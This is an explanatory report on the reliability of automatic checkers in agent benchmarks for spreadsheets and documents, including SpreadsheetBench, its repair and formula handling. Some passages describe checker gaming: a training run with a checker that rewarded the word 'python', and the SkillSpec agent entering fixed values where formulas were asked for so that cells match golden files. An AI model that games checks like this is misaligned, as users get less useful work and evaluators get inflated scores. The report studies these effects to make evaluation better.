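# Reliability of automatic checkers for documents, spreadsheets and extracted fields in agent benchmarks

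## How a program grades an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it open files, run commands, click through applications and save the results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents and a method of grading them. Many benchmarks set ordinary office work, such as correcting a spreadsheet, drafting a memo or copying details from invoices into a database. The grader is usually a program called a verifier, or checker. It inspects the artifact, meaning the file or record the agent leaves behind, and returns pass, fail or a score.

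Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, an analysis from the data company Scale AI, point out that a grading program gives the same input the same score every time, costs little to run and cannot be persuaded to change a score. They also note that a program misses anything it was not written to check and may fail an agent that reached a good result in an unexpected way. A benchmark score therefore depends both on the agent's work and on how well the program tells good work from bad.

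### Ten invoices, a workbook and a memo

Suppose a benchmark gives an agent a folder with ten supplier invoices as PDFs, a workbook with six column headings and no rows, and a memo template containing only a letterhead. The agent must enter every invoice in the workbook, add a formula for the grand total, and write a one-page memo that states the total and names the supplier the company owes most. The correct total is £48,310.00, and the correct supplier is Harlow. The agent reads the PDFs, fills in the rows, writes the memo, saves both files and stops.

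The verifier starts by fetching the artifact. If the agent left the workbook open with unsaved changes, the copy on disk is still empty. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, runs clean-up commands, such as activating a window or saving a file, before it copies anything out of the virtual machine for grading.

The next component is the reader, the code that turns a file into data a program can test. Modern Office files are compressed bundles of tagged text. Libraries such as openpyxl (for Excel) and python-docx (for Word) present that text as cells and paragraphs. When the libraries do not cover a property, OSWorld parses the underlying text directly. Later checks cannot test anything the reader leaves out.

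The verifier then makes eight checks in the invoice task. Five are on the workbook: the file opens, the six headings are in place, ten rows have the right invoice numbers, the ten amounts are correct to the penny, and the grand-total cell holds 48,310.00. The other three check that the memo file opens, fits on one page, and includes both "Harlow" and "48,310.00".

Finally, the program combines the eight results using a rule the author chose, and the choice can greatly affect the score. With equal weights, a workbook whose only error is a grand total of 43,810.00, with two digits wrong, still scores seven out of eight, or 87.5%. If every check must pass, the same workbook scores zero. A hard gate is a middle option in which a wrong grand total fails the whole task, but if the total is right, the other checks produce a graded score.

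All-or-nothing grading also has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld 2.0, a later benchmark with longer workflows, in which an agent must search a mailbox, pick out the one genuine approval letter from several false ones and draw up a checklist covering ten files. The grader made only one comparison, at the end, and a leading model scored 0 where two weaker models scored 1. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, use both partial and all-or-nothing scores. In the easiest tier of their OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks on Office files, a file can receive 10 points for being readable, 10 for its structure, 70 for the requested change and 10 if everything else is unchanged, but it counts as a success only if it passes every check.

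### Three designs

The oldest method is to compare the agent's output with a golden file, the finished output that the benchmark's authors prepared themselves. The authors need to work out the answer anyway, so the reference takes little extra work, and the verifier can check the output against it cell by cell. But the golden file is only one of the acceptable outputs. If it lists the invoices by supplier and the agent lists them by date, a plain comparison finds differences in nearly every row. Authors can reduce this problem by comparing only certain cells, or by normalisation, which converts values to a common form (one date format, for instance) before the comparison.

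A second design tests the agent's output against stated conditions instead of a reference file. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document operations, uses verifiers of this type. Its Excel checks test that a formula is present and computes the right result. Its Word checks read heading styles and table cells from the document's structure, so text that only looks like a heading does not pass. This design leaves the agent free to choose its layout, but it makes more work for whoever writes the checks, because they have to think of each requirement beforehand and any they forget goes ungraded.

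If the task had told the agent to enter the invoices in an accounting system instead of producing a file, the verifier would query the system's records. WorkArena, whose tasks run on the business platform ServiceNow, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, both work this way. The typical weakness of such verifiers is that they miss unwanted extra changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), an audit of the two benchmarks, found that some AppWorld verifiers do not count records they should count, and that in WorkArena a flag marking a changed field can disappear. In the invoice example, a verifier that only checks for the ten expected entries would pass an agent that had also entered an eleventh, and the company would pay an invoice it had never received.

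Benchmark authors mix these designs. OSWorld compares some Office files with a golden file and checks particular attributes of others, such as page style or frozen panes.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can pass a wrong artifact, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. In the invoice task, small and natural choices by the person who wrote the checks can easily cause either error.

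| Artifact | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Workbook | The agent types 48,310.00 into the total cell where the task required a formula. The reader returns only values, so the cell passes. | The agent sorts the rows by date, which the instruction allows. The verifier compares them in order with a golden file sorted by supplier. |
| Memo | The memo claims that the company owes £48,310.00 to Harlow alone. The verifier searches for the name and the figure and finds both. | The memo gives the total as "£48,310". The verifier searches for "48,310.00". |
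| Extracted field | The agent records invoice number 10471 where the PDF has 1047. The verifier tests only whether "1047" occurs in the answer. | The agent records the due date as "3 April 2026". The verifier expects the text "2026-04-03". |

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents rerun the code of published research and report figures from the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CORE-Bench task whose answer appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart. The expected answer came from the chart, so the grader marked the agent wrong for giving the unrounded figure.

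Whether a checker's verdict is an error can be a matter of judgement. On the 50 easy tasks of OfficeEditBench, OpenAI's agent Codex made every requested change but failed eight tasks. In each of those eight, a worksheet hidden in the original workbook was visible in the edited one. Wu and Wu treat this as a real unrequested change, but caution that it does not by itself make the workbook unusable. An accountant might not mind it. Evaluators can count false rejections only after deciding what a correct artifact is, and the task instruction does not always specify that.

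### Four artifacts for testing a verifier

The natural way to test a verifier is to feed it artifacts whose quality is already known. Four kinds matter most.

- The reference is a correct artifact, usually the authors' own solution. It should pass.
- The no-op is the result of doing nothing: here, the empty workbook and the blank memo template. It should fail.
- The near-miss is wrong in exactly one respect, like the workbook with 43,810.00 in its total cell. It should fail too.
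- The valid variant is correct but differs in form from the golden file, for example by listing the invoices in another order. It should pass.

Each kind of test case exposes a fault that the others can miss. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screens its test cases against three deliberately useless verifiers. The first accepts everything, and any wrong artifact exposes it. The second rejects everything, and a correct artifact exposes it. The third accepts only the reference solution, and only a valid variant exposes it. One could add a fourth, which passes any file that differs from the starting file. It grades the reference, the no-op and the valid variant correctly, so only a near-miss exposes it.

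The no-op, a submission that leaves the files unchanged, deserves more attention than it usually gets. With equal weights, the untouched invoice folder scores four out of eight because both files open, the headings are in place and the blank memo fits on one page. Shi and colleagues report that weak checks like these let blank templates or unedited originals score over 80%.

Wu and Wu ran three of the four kinds of test on their easy tasks. The verifiers accepted all 50 references, rejected all 50 unchanged inputs, and rejected all 50 near-misses, which combined the correct edit with one unrelated change. The near-misses averaged 90 points out of 100, so a pass mark of 90 or lower would have accepted most or all of them. Wu and Wu did not test valid variants, which would have helped show whether the verifiers reject legitimate work. They acknowledge that their references and checks may share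 assumptions, and that checks for exact text or a particular form of a formula may reject legitimate work.

### Recorded scores and true scores

Two error rates are enough to work out what a verifier does to a score. Let *s* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong artifacts that pass) and *b* the false-rejection rate (the share of correct artifacts that fail). Passes come from correct work that survives the verifier and from wrong work that slips through, so

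recorded score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

A verifier with *a* = 5% and *b* = 10% passes 5% of wrong artifacts and fails 10% of correct ones. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and actually succeeds at 30% of them, the verifier fails 30 of the 300 correct artifacts and 665 of the 700 wrong ones, so 30 of the 695 recorded failures, about 4%, are the verifier's mistakes. If the agent succeeds at 90%, the verifier fails 90 of the 900 correct artifacts and 95 of the 100 wrong ones, so 90 of the 185 recorded failures, about 49%, are mistakes.

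| True success rate | Recorded score | Recorded failures that are really correct work | Recorded passes that are really wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | 4% | 11% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 14% | 4% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 91% | 0.1% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row, but a better agent produces more correct work that the verifier can wrongly reject. At a true success rate of 30%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the score is close to correct, which is one reason such faults can go unnoticed for years. A perfect agent would score 90%, and an observer might well conclude that the remaining tasks were very hard. The verifier also multiplies differences between agents by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.85, so a true gap of ten points appears as 8.5.

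If both error rates are known, the true success rate can be calculated from the recorded score: *s* = (recorded score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges, which are language models used as graders. A recorded score of 81.5% is corrected to the true 90%. But the correction needs accurate error rates. If *b* were wrongly estimated at 5%, the result would be 85%.

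A more serious objection is that *a* and *b* may differ between agents. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes sound answers that failed because their wording or headings did not match the grader's pattern, and suggests that stronger models are the most likely to avoid such mismatches. If *b* fell to 3% for the agent with a 90% success rate, the share of its failures that are mistaken would drop from 49% to about 22%, still far above 4%. But *b* can also be higher for a capable agent, because it gets far enough to find correct solutions that the author did not anticipate. Nadgir and colleagues found most of CORE-Bench's faults only after agents had become good at it, because earlier agents had got stuck on software installation and seldom reached the point where the grading could go wrong.

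Software benchmarks, which grade code by running tests on it, provide the best evidence that the effect is real. OpenAI audited tasks that its models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working code (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, February 2026). This figure counts tasks, chosen because models failed them, so it is not an estimate of *b*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, and the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained. The evidence is thinner for web and desktop work, but Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, judged that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were scored wrongly.

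Checker errors also make rankings less reliable when the leading agents' scores are close. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. That rate varied between agents by about two points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

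### When the score becomes a reward

Verifiers are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show that the same arithmetic applies here. Common methods compare several attempts at the same task, which cancels the average score given to wrong work and leaves the useful signal multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If this factor is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

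Models can tolerate a surprising number of random checker errors during training. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. A verifier for office files, however, repeats the same errors. If the memo check looks for "48,310.00" anywhere in the text, it will pass a page of loose numbers every time, and a model that produces such a page will be rewarded for doing it again. In a controlled experiment, Gupta and Joshi used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. False rejections also distort behaviour. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

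Repeatable errors do not always do this much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short programming exercises, rewarding one group with the original weak tests and another with a much larger set. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on new exercises. Most of the wrong programs that earned reward were ordinary mistakes the models already made before training, and the models did not learn to make more of them over 400 training steps. This result comes from small models and short runs. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers for agents that work with files and applications, but no training studies.

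## SpreadsheetBench: comparing cells with a golden workbook

SpreadsheetBench grades an agent by comparing cells in its finished workbook with the same cells in a golden file. Researchers at Renmin University of China, Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI released it in 2024. A repaired subset followed in 2025 and a harder second version in 2026. Companies that sell spreadsheet agents run the benchmark to advertise their products. The benchmark's errors are unusually well documented because two of these companies have published reviews of the tasks their agents failed.

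### Forum questions and three workbooks each

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 912 questions from four Excel forums and blogs. Each question had an accepted solution, came with a workbook and suited automatic testing. GPT-4 condensed each discussion into one instruction. Twenty annotators then checked the instructions, applied the forum solutions to the workbooks and saved the results as golden files.

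In one task, column A holds labels such as "2014_09_D2_Reminder_EN", and the user wants the month in column B. A solution has to find "09" in the label, look it up in a small table on the same sheet and write "SEP". The annotators specified that the answers go in cells B3 to B14. Without such a range, an agent could put twelve correct months in column F and fail. But the checker compares only the cells in the range, so an agent could type in the correct months, delete the lookup table and still pass.

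The correct answers in that workbook are four SEPs, six OCTs and two NOVs. A program that wrote those twelve words in order would match the golden file without looking anything up. To catch this, the annotators changed the data in the original workbook twice and worked out the answers again. Most questions therefore have three input workbooks, and the benchmark has 2,729 in total. The model writes one program, and the evaluators run it on all three workbooks, so a program with the fixed list fails when the labels change.

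Ma and colleagues also told annotators to include awkward cases that real users meet. In one altered workbook, cell H3 is empty, so the correct result in J3 is also empty. GPT-4o's program treated the empty cell as zero and got J3 wrong. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that with 912 questions they could not design such cases carefully for each one.

This protection depends on having a program to run again. Some newer agents edit the open workbook directly and leave no program. If evaluators then grade just the workbook the agent saw, an answer that works only for that workbook passes.

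### Soft and hard scores

With several workbooks per question, a solution can be partly right. Ma and colleagues report two scores. Let *N* be the number of questions and *T*ᵢ the number of workbooks for question *i*. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the output for workbook *j* of question *i* matches its golden file, and 0 if it does not. Then

soft score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

hard score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 if *r*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *j*, otherwise 0).

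Suppose an agent answers three questions with three workbooks each, and its programs pass on all three workbooks for the first question, two for the second and none for the third. Its soft score is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 55.6%. Its hard score is 1/3, or 33.3%, because only the first question's program passes on all three workbooks.

GPT-4o, the best general model in the 2024 tests, had a soft score of 18.35% and a hard score of 15.02%. Four Excel experts tried 50 of the questions and scored 71.33% and 62.00% respectively. Ma and colleagues took this gap as a sign of how much models still had to improve. Oddly, the experts also failed 38% of questions that forum users had already solved, and the repair of the benchmark a year later suggests that faulty tasks caused some of those failures.

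### When two cells match

Two cells can look alike in Excel but hold different data, so the evaluation script normalises values before comparing them. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study that reuses SpreadsheetBench, describes the script's rules. *SheetAlign* (2026), which presents a spreadsheet agent, describes nearly the same rules in a related comparison program. Each rule prevents some false rejections, but most also accept doubtful matches.

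| Cell content | Rule | Doubtful pair that matches | Reasonable pair that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Round to two decimals | 0.046 and 0.054 | 2.344 and 2.346 |
| Text that reads as a number | Convert to a number | The product code "007" and the number 7 | The text "67%" and the number 0.67 |
| Date | Convert to Excel's day count, in whole days | 9 a.m. and 11 a.m. on the same day | A true date and the text "3 April 2026" |
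| Time | Keep hours and minutes | 10:15:05 and 10:15:50 | 10:14:59 and 10:15:00 |
| Empty cell | Treat a missing value and an empty text as equal | – | An empty cell and a zero, where the user would accept either |

Rounding to two decimals suits amounts of money but can hide errors in percentages, which Excel stores as fractions. Interest rates of 4.6% and 5.4% both round to 0.05 and match, though the difference on a £1 million loan is £8,000 a year in interest. The date rule can also miss errors. Excel stores 3 April 2026 as the number 46115 and uses the cell's format to show it as a date. If an agent loses the format, the cell displays "46115" but still matches.

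The script does not compare formatting. One worked example in the 2024 paper asks for the correct predictions in a table of football predictions to be marked in yellow. This changes no values, so a comparison of values alone would pass an unedited workbook. Formulas are a separate problem because the script reads their results, which some program has to calculate first.

*AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, uses a looser comparison. Unless the task prescribes an exact layout, it accepts reordered rows and columns, extra columns and numerical differences of up to one millionth, so it would accept a sorted table that SpreadsheetBench rejects. On large sheets, however, it compares only a sample of the content, so it can miss a single wrong cell.

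### An early check of the metric

Ma and colleagues tested their own checker in 2024. They drew 50 questions with three workbooks each and had an annotator judge GPT-4o's outputs. Every output that passed the checker was correct. The annotator also judged 3.8% of the failed outputs correct. These came from two of the 50 questions. In one, the program wrote the right answers but also put "None-001" in six cells below them. In the other, it kept the right rows but added unwanted column headers.

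The 3.8% is a share of the outputs that failed the check, and most of GPT-4o's outputs failed. The false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejected, is more useful and is higher. If GPT-4o did as well on this sample as on the whole benchmark, about 27 of the 150 outputs passed and 123 failed. About five of those failures were correct, so the checker rejected roughly five of 32 correct outputs, or 15%.

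That estimate rests on two debatable questions. Someone who opened the first workbook would probably want the six cells containing "None-001" removed, and might agree with the checker. The finding on false acceptance has firmer support, since none of more than 110 wrong outputs passed. But GPT-4o was a weak agent on this benchmark, and its wrong answers may have been easier to catch than a better agent's near-misses.

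### The 2025 repair

In October 2025 Shortcut (2025), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, listed its own product at 59.25% on the 912 tasks and Microsoft's Copilot at 57.2%. By December the best score was 68.9%. By the earlier arithmetic, the checker's mistakes could account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Also in December, Shortcut published *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), a repaired subset it had prepared with the benchmark's original authors.

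The review had four layers, L0 to L3. In L0, Shortcut ran its agent on each task several times. When the agent repeatedly gave the same failing answer, the task went to the front of the queue for human review. For L1, the company tested dozens of spreadsheet professionals on real tasks from the benchmark and hired those who passed, about a fifth. The new hires examined every task and recommended a clarification, a correction or removal. In L2, Shortcut's data team checked these recommendations. In L3, the original authors reviewed the whole set and cut the tasks that a simple agent could already solve.

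The reviewers modified 382 tasks, changing 375 instructions, 93 golden files and 45 input files, often more than one of these in the same task. They removed another 216 because no edit would have made automatic grading reliable. The original authors then cut 296 of the remaining 696 tasks as too easy, leaving the final 400. Only 314 of the original 912 tasks, about a third, passed the first three layers unchanged.

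Most repairs changed the instructions. Forum users can leave out many details because a human helper will guess or ask. If the instruction does not specify a date format or how to handle a blank entry, an agent has to choose, and the golden file contains only one choice. Clarifying the instruction makes the choice explicit, but it also makes the task less like the original request, because much of the difficulty in real spreadsheet work is finding out what the user means.

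Some questions are clear enough to a reader but have more than one correct answer. For example, a request to remove duplicates may not specify whether to keep the first or the last copy. Either result can be correct, but an exact comparison rejects one of them.

Volatile functions cause a different fault. Each time Excel recalculates a workbook, TODAY() and NOW() return the current date and time, and RAND() returns a new random number. If a user wants to know how many days an invoice is overdue, the golden file holds the number that was right on the day the annotator saved it, but a correct formula gives a different number the next day. If the golden file contains random numbers, an agent could match them only by chance.

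Common spreadsheet libraries can read colours, borders and fonts, so Shortcut overstates the problem when it also lists these as things a program cannot verify. The value comparison in SpreadsheetBench leaves them out, and a script that included them would need a rule for which shades count as yellow.

To show that the repair had worked, Shortcut ran its agent four times on the 400 tasks. The runs scored between 84.8% and 88.4%, averaging 86%, and the agent solved 98.2% of the tasks at least once. The company took the 98.2% figure as evidence that the tasks now have unambiguous answers. This evidence is weak because an agent that picks at random between two valid readings of a task will match the golden file's reading at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

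Shortcut acknowledges that prioritizing reliable grading over preserving difficulty introduced a selection bias, so the subset may be easier overall than the original. Removing 296 easy tasks has the opposite effect, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. Scores on the original 912 tasks and the 400-task subset are therefore not comparable. Shortcut's role as both curator and agent developer may have added another bias. Its agent flagged the tasks that reviewers saw first, so disputes were most likely to get attention when the agent had settled on an answer. Human specialists read every task and the original authors made the final decisions, which limits this bias.

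### Two companies review their misses

The Verified subset was meant to have one right answer per task. Two vendors' accounts of their own runs in 2026 give some idea of how close it came, though both vendors have an interest in finding that their failures were not their own fault.

The company behind GPT for Excel reviewed its SpreadsheetBench results in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. Its agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, solved 370 of the 400 tasks at the first attempt. The company examined the other 30 and called 11 real failures and 19 debatable.

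In one debatable task, the agent had to write a percentage followed by the words "WIN RATE". The instruction specifies an integer percentage and gives "67% WIN RATE" as an example, but then mentions a ".00 decimal". The agent followed the example, while the golden file has 66.67%. As plain numbers, 0.67 and 0.6667 would have matched after rounding, but the added words turn the cells into text that doesn't match. In another task, the agent had to remove blank rows above a cell containing "Code". It removed rows that were completely empty, but the instruction could also mean rows with nothing in column A.

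The company, GPT for Work, proposed 21 corrections to the maintainers. It described six as wrongly named files, six as real evaluation errors and nine as debatable readings of the instruction. The maintainers agreed with four and adjusted the score. The other 17 remain disputed between a vendor that wants a higher score and maintainers who are defending their own golden files. The agent's true success rate would be the recorded 92.5% if none of the 19 debatable answers were sound, and 97.25% if all of them were. In the second case, 63% of its recorded failures would be false rejections.

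The other account comes from GRID, a company that makes a spreadsheet calculation engine. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports a score of 91.25% and describes how the company's agent behaved over six months of repeated runs. A typical run fails 35 to 45 of the 400 tasks, but the failed tasks vary from run to run. In seven recent runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, only 14 tasks failed every time. Three tasks, which Sigurðarson calls "arguably defective", had never passed in any run the company had recorded, with any model.

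### Agent variance and checker error

GRID measured the variation by running the same agent, with the same model and settings, five times on a fixed sample of 100 tasks. Twelve tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. In an earlier group of four runs with an older model, 14 of 100 tasks had mixed results. The company had set the model to choose the most likely word fragment at every step, which should remove most randomness, but small differences still grew into different workbooks over twenty or more rounds of reading and editing.

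If 12% of the 400 tasks behaved like coin tosses, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about one percentage point, and about one pair of runs in ten would differ by more than two. On the leaderboard that GPT for Work describes, the company DealGlass leads with 94.25%, ahead of GPT for Excel at 92.5% and GRID at 91.25%. With one run each, the order of agents with such close scores is not very informative.

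Variation between runs can also create a false improvement. GRID once re-ran only the tasks that had failed that day, and the score rose from about 82% to 85.7%. The gain disappeared in a later full run because some tasks that had passed earlier now failed. GPT for Work ran each of its 11 real failures ten more times and found that seven succeeded at least half the time, which it attributes to variance. This result needs the same caution, because GPT for Work reports no re-runs of its 370 passes, some of which presumably also depended on chance.

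The comparison script always gives the same file the same verdict, so if the verdict changes between runs, the agent produced a different file, but both files may be good. An agent that sometimes deletes only empty rows, and sometimes deletes every row with nothing in column A, will pass the "Code" task in some runs and fail it in others. The agent will look unreliable, although a user might have accepted either workbook. An evaluator can tell this kind of checker error from real variance in quality only by opening the files.

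The three tasks that never passed (0.75% of the 400 tasks) give a low count of faulty grading in the Verified subset, because they leave out every task whose golden file matches one valid answer and rejects another. GPT for Work's 19 debatable misses (4.75%) give a high count, because the company decided which misses were debatable. The two counts come from different agents, but even 4.75% is far below the share of the original 912 tasks that needed repair or removal.

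### Learning the golden file's conventions

When a task has two valid answers, an agent can raise its score by learning which one the annotator preferred. Sigurðarson warns that reliably getting such tasks right can mean a company has fitted its prompts and tools to the benchmark without solving a more general problem. Companies had many opportunities to do this. GRID's agent started at around 75% and settled at 85–90% after months of work on prompts and tools. GPT for Work says it fed each of its 11 real failures back into its agent. For comparison, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of another company's agent, cites a leaderboard score of 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt.

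Much of this improvement was real. GRID estimates that 10–15% of its early agent's failures came from faults in the code that saved workbooks, which a user would also have noticed. Neither company has measured how much of the rest of the improvement came from learning the golden files' conventions.

The clearest example of such learning comes from an agent, based on GPT-5.4, that revises its own written instructions after practice. *SkillSpec* (2026) prints the changes the agent made after its first round on SpreadsheetBench. The new instructions were to treat a request to write a formula as a request to make the correct result appear in the cell, by calculating the answer in Python and entering it as a fixed value.

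Part of this is justified, because the Python library the agent uses writes a formula without calculating it, so a checker that opens the file straight away finds an empty result. But a person who asks for a formula usually wants a cell that updates when the data change. A fixed value matches the golden file but is much less useful to that person. Testing on three workbooks would not expose the problem, because the Python program calculates new values for each one.

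Yu and colleagues keep SpreadsheetBench practice tasks separate from test tasks, a common guard against memorised answers. This separation does not remove conventions shared by the two sets, since both come from the same annotators and are graded by the same script. A habit of writing fixed values would help an agent equally on tasks it had never seen. One could test whether a tuned agent had learned the annotators' preferences by choosing tasks with two valid answers and preparing a golden file for each. If it had, it would match the original file far more often than an untuned agent.

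### SpreadsheetBench 2

Forum questions mostly concern one small range of cells. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, such as completing a bank's financial model or finding errors planted in a company valuation. On average, a workbook has 11.8 sheets and a correct solution changes 593.5 cells. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks.

Its checker first compares the input workbook with the golden file to find the target cells, which are the ones that differ and that the agent has to change. The benchmark reports two scores. *Modification* is the share of target cells whose calculated values match the golden file, averaged over tasks. *Accuracy* is the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook matches, including those that should not have changed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original tests, had the following results.

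| Task type | Tasks | Average cells to change | Modification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Charts | 24 | 88.3 | – | 62.50% |
| All | 321 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

The two totals cover different tasks because charts, which a vision model grades against a checklist, count only towards accuracy. Excluding charts, the model being tested changed 77.2% of target cells correctly and completed 97 of 297 tasks (32.7%).

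Most of this difference arises because accuracy requires hundreds of cells to be right at once. An agent that gets 594 of 600 target cells right scores 99% on modification and 0% on accuracy. Even if each cell had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 600 would be right only 55% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because one wrong formula feeds many other cells. In one debugging task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to repair a 13-sheet workbook that counted some amounts twice. It found all three faults but repaired only two. It scored 89.74% on modification, but a cell that should have shown 1,094.14 showed 1,259.34. Failing the whole task is reasonable, because the workbook still could not be relied on.

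The strict rule also catches unwanted changes outside the answer range, which the 2024 checker ignored. In another debugging task, the agent had to correct font colours in a valuation model. It changed the value in cell C90 from −0.3 to 0.3, although only the colour was wrong. In a banking model, it filled empty cells that formulas elsewhere treated as zero, and one cell that should have held 0.0236 then showed an error. The agents' prompt forbids altering cells that already contain values unless the instruction calls for it, so the rule tests a requirement the agents were given.

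A smaller comparison suggests that the two scores measure different things. Four sets of agent software, all using GLM-5, scored within four points of each other on modification, but their accuracy ranged from 8.66% to 15.45%. The comparison used only 50 tasks, so the accuracy gap amounts to three or four of them.

The strict rule can also reject good work. *SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that exact matching may miss equivalent solutions written in a different form. This problem seems most likely in the debugging tasks. In one, the agent is told to audit a file thoroughly for hardcoded values, inconsistent naming, best-practice violations and any other issues. An agent that took this literally might fail because it corrected an awkward label that the annotators had left alone.

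One hard case is a financial-modelling task in which the agent had to calculate a company's debt-to-equity ratio. The agent counted both long-term and short-term borrowing, following the neighbouring formula for another debt ratio. The golden file counts only long-term borrowing, which *SpreadsheetBench 2* treats as the conventional definition, but analysts use both definitions. The request didn't specify which one to use, though the workbook may have contained enough information to decide, as the paper suggests.

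The published rules give no numerical tolerance, so it is unclear whether two results that differ in the sixth decimal place match. They define target cells by values and formulas, yet the benchmark also grades repairs that change only a font colour, so the checker apparently reads some formatting too. The paper describes the chart results as the average share of checklist items passed, but on the project's website, Ma, Zhang and colleagues say that a chart counts as correct if it passes more than 70% of its items. The figure of 62.50% is exactly 15 charts out of 24, which fits the website's rule.

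The preparation was much more careful than in 2024. For each task, two finance professionals who had not written it tried to solve it using only the instruction and the input workbook, then compared their solutions with the golden file. The reviewers dropped about 80 of about 400 candidate tasks. They accepted 225 in the first round, 80 in the second and 16 in the third, so 96 of the 321 released tasks needed repair. The paper reports over 90% agreement between reviewers. This process should have removed many ambiguous instructions like those in the first version. However, it tested the tasks and golden files more than the comparison program, and the paper reports no trial of the program on valid variants or near-misses.

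*Back to the Future* (2026), a benchmark for creating spreadsheets, scores components separately instead of giving an all-or-nothing result. It gives full credit to differently written formulas that calculate the same value, and partial credit to a chart of a related type. An almost finished workbook can therefore earn some credit, but one with a high total score can still contain a wrong figure.

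*SpreadsheetBench 2* gives no error bars because running the models is expensive. Its tasks take far more steps than the forum questions on which GRID saw one task in eight flip between passing and failing. Its leaderboard listed only eight models in June 2026, all tested by the researchers in March. In late July, Sigurðarson found that the best score was still 34.9%. Newer models may do much better, and no vendor had yet spent months tuning an agent to these golden files.

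## Stored values, formulas and the program that recalculates them

SpreadsheetBench compares the values in cells, but a cell with a formula has a value only after a program has calculated it. An Excel file stores the formula and its last calculated result separately. For example, a cell that adds three numbers might contain `<f>SUM(B2:B4)</f>` followed by `<v>250</v>`. If a program writes only the formula, the file has no stored result for a verifier to read. A verifier that reads only the result can't distinguish a value calculated by a formula from one entered directly.

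Agents usually edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that many verifiers also use to read them. The library never evaluates formulas, according to its documentation page *Simple Formualae*. Its data_only option determines whether it returns a cell's formula or "the value stored the last time Excel read the sheet" (openpyxl, *Simple usage*). A verifier that needs both has to open the file twice, so one user requested access to both at once (Letzler, *please support access to the precomputed value and the formula simultaneously*).

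Saving a workbook with openpyxl also removes the stored results of formulas the agent never touched. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, Isabaev describes changing two numbers on one sheet, after which the formulas on another sheet read as missing values. Excel would recalculate those values when it opened the file. Isabaev then loaded the new file with data_only=True and saved it again, which replaced the formulas with blank cells. A verifier that reads stored values gets blanks from both files, but only the second file has lost its formulas.

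### One sum, step by step

Suppose cells B2 to B4 hold 120, 80 and 50. The task asks for a formula in B5 that adds them, and the golden file, saved in Excel, has 250 there. The agent writes =SUM(B2:B4) with openpyxl. LibreOffice, a free office suite that can run on a server without a screen, recalculates the workbook and stores 250. The verifier confirms that B5 holds a formula, compares the stored value with the golden file and passes the cell. Leaving out a step has these effects:

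| Missing step | Content of B5 | What the verifier finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | =SUM(B2:B4) | A formula and 250 | Pass, correctly |
| The agent writes no formula, and the verifier does not look for one | 250, typed in | 250 | Pass: false acceptance |
| No program recalculates the agent's file | =SUM(B2:B4) | An empty value against 250 | Fail: false rejection |
| No program recalculates either file, and openpyxl saved both | =SUM(B2:B3), which omits a cell | An empty value on both sides | Pass: false acceptance |
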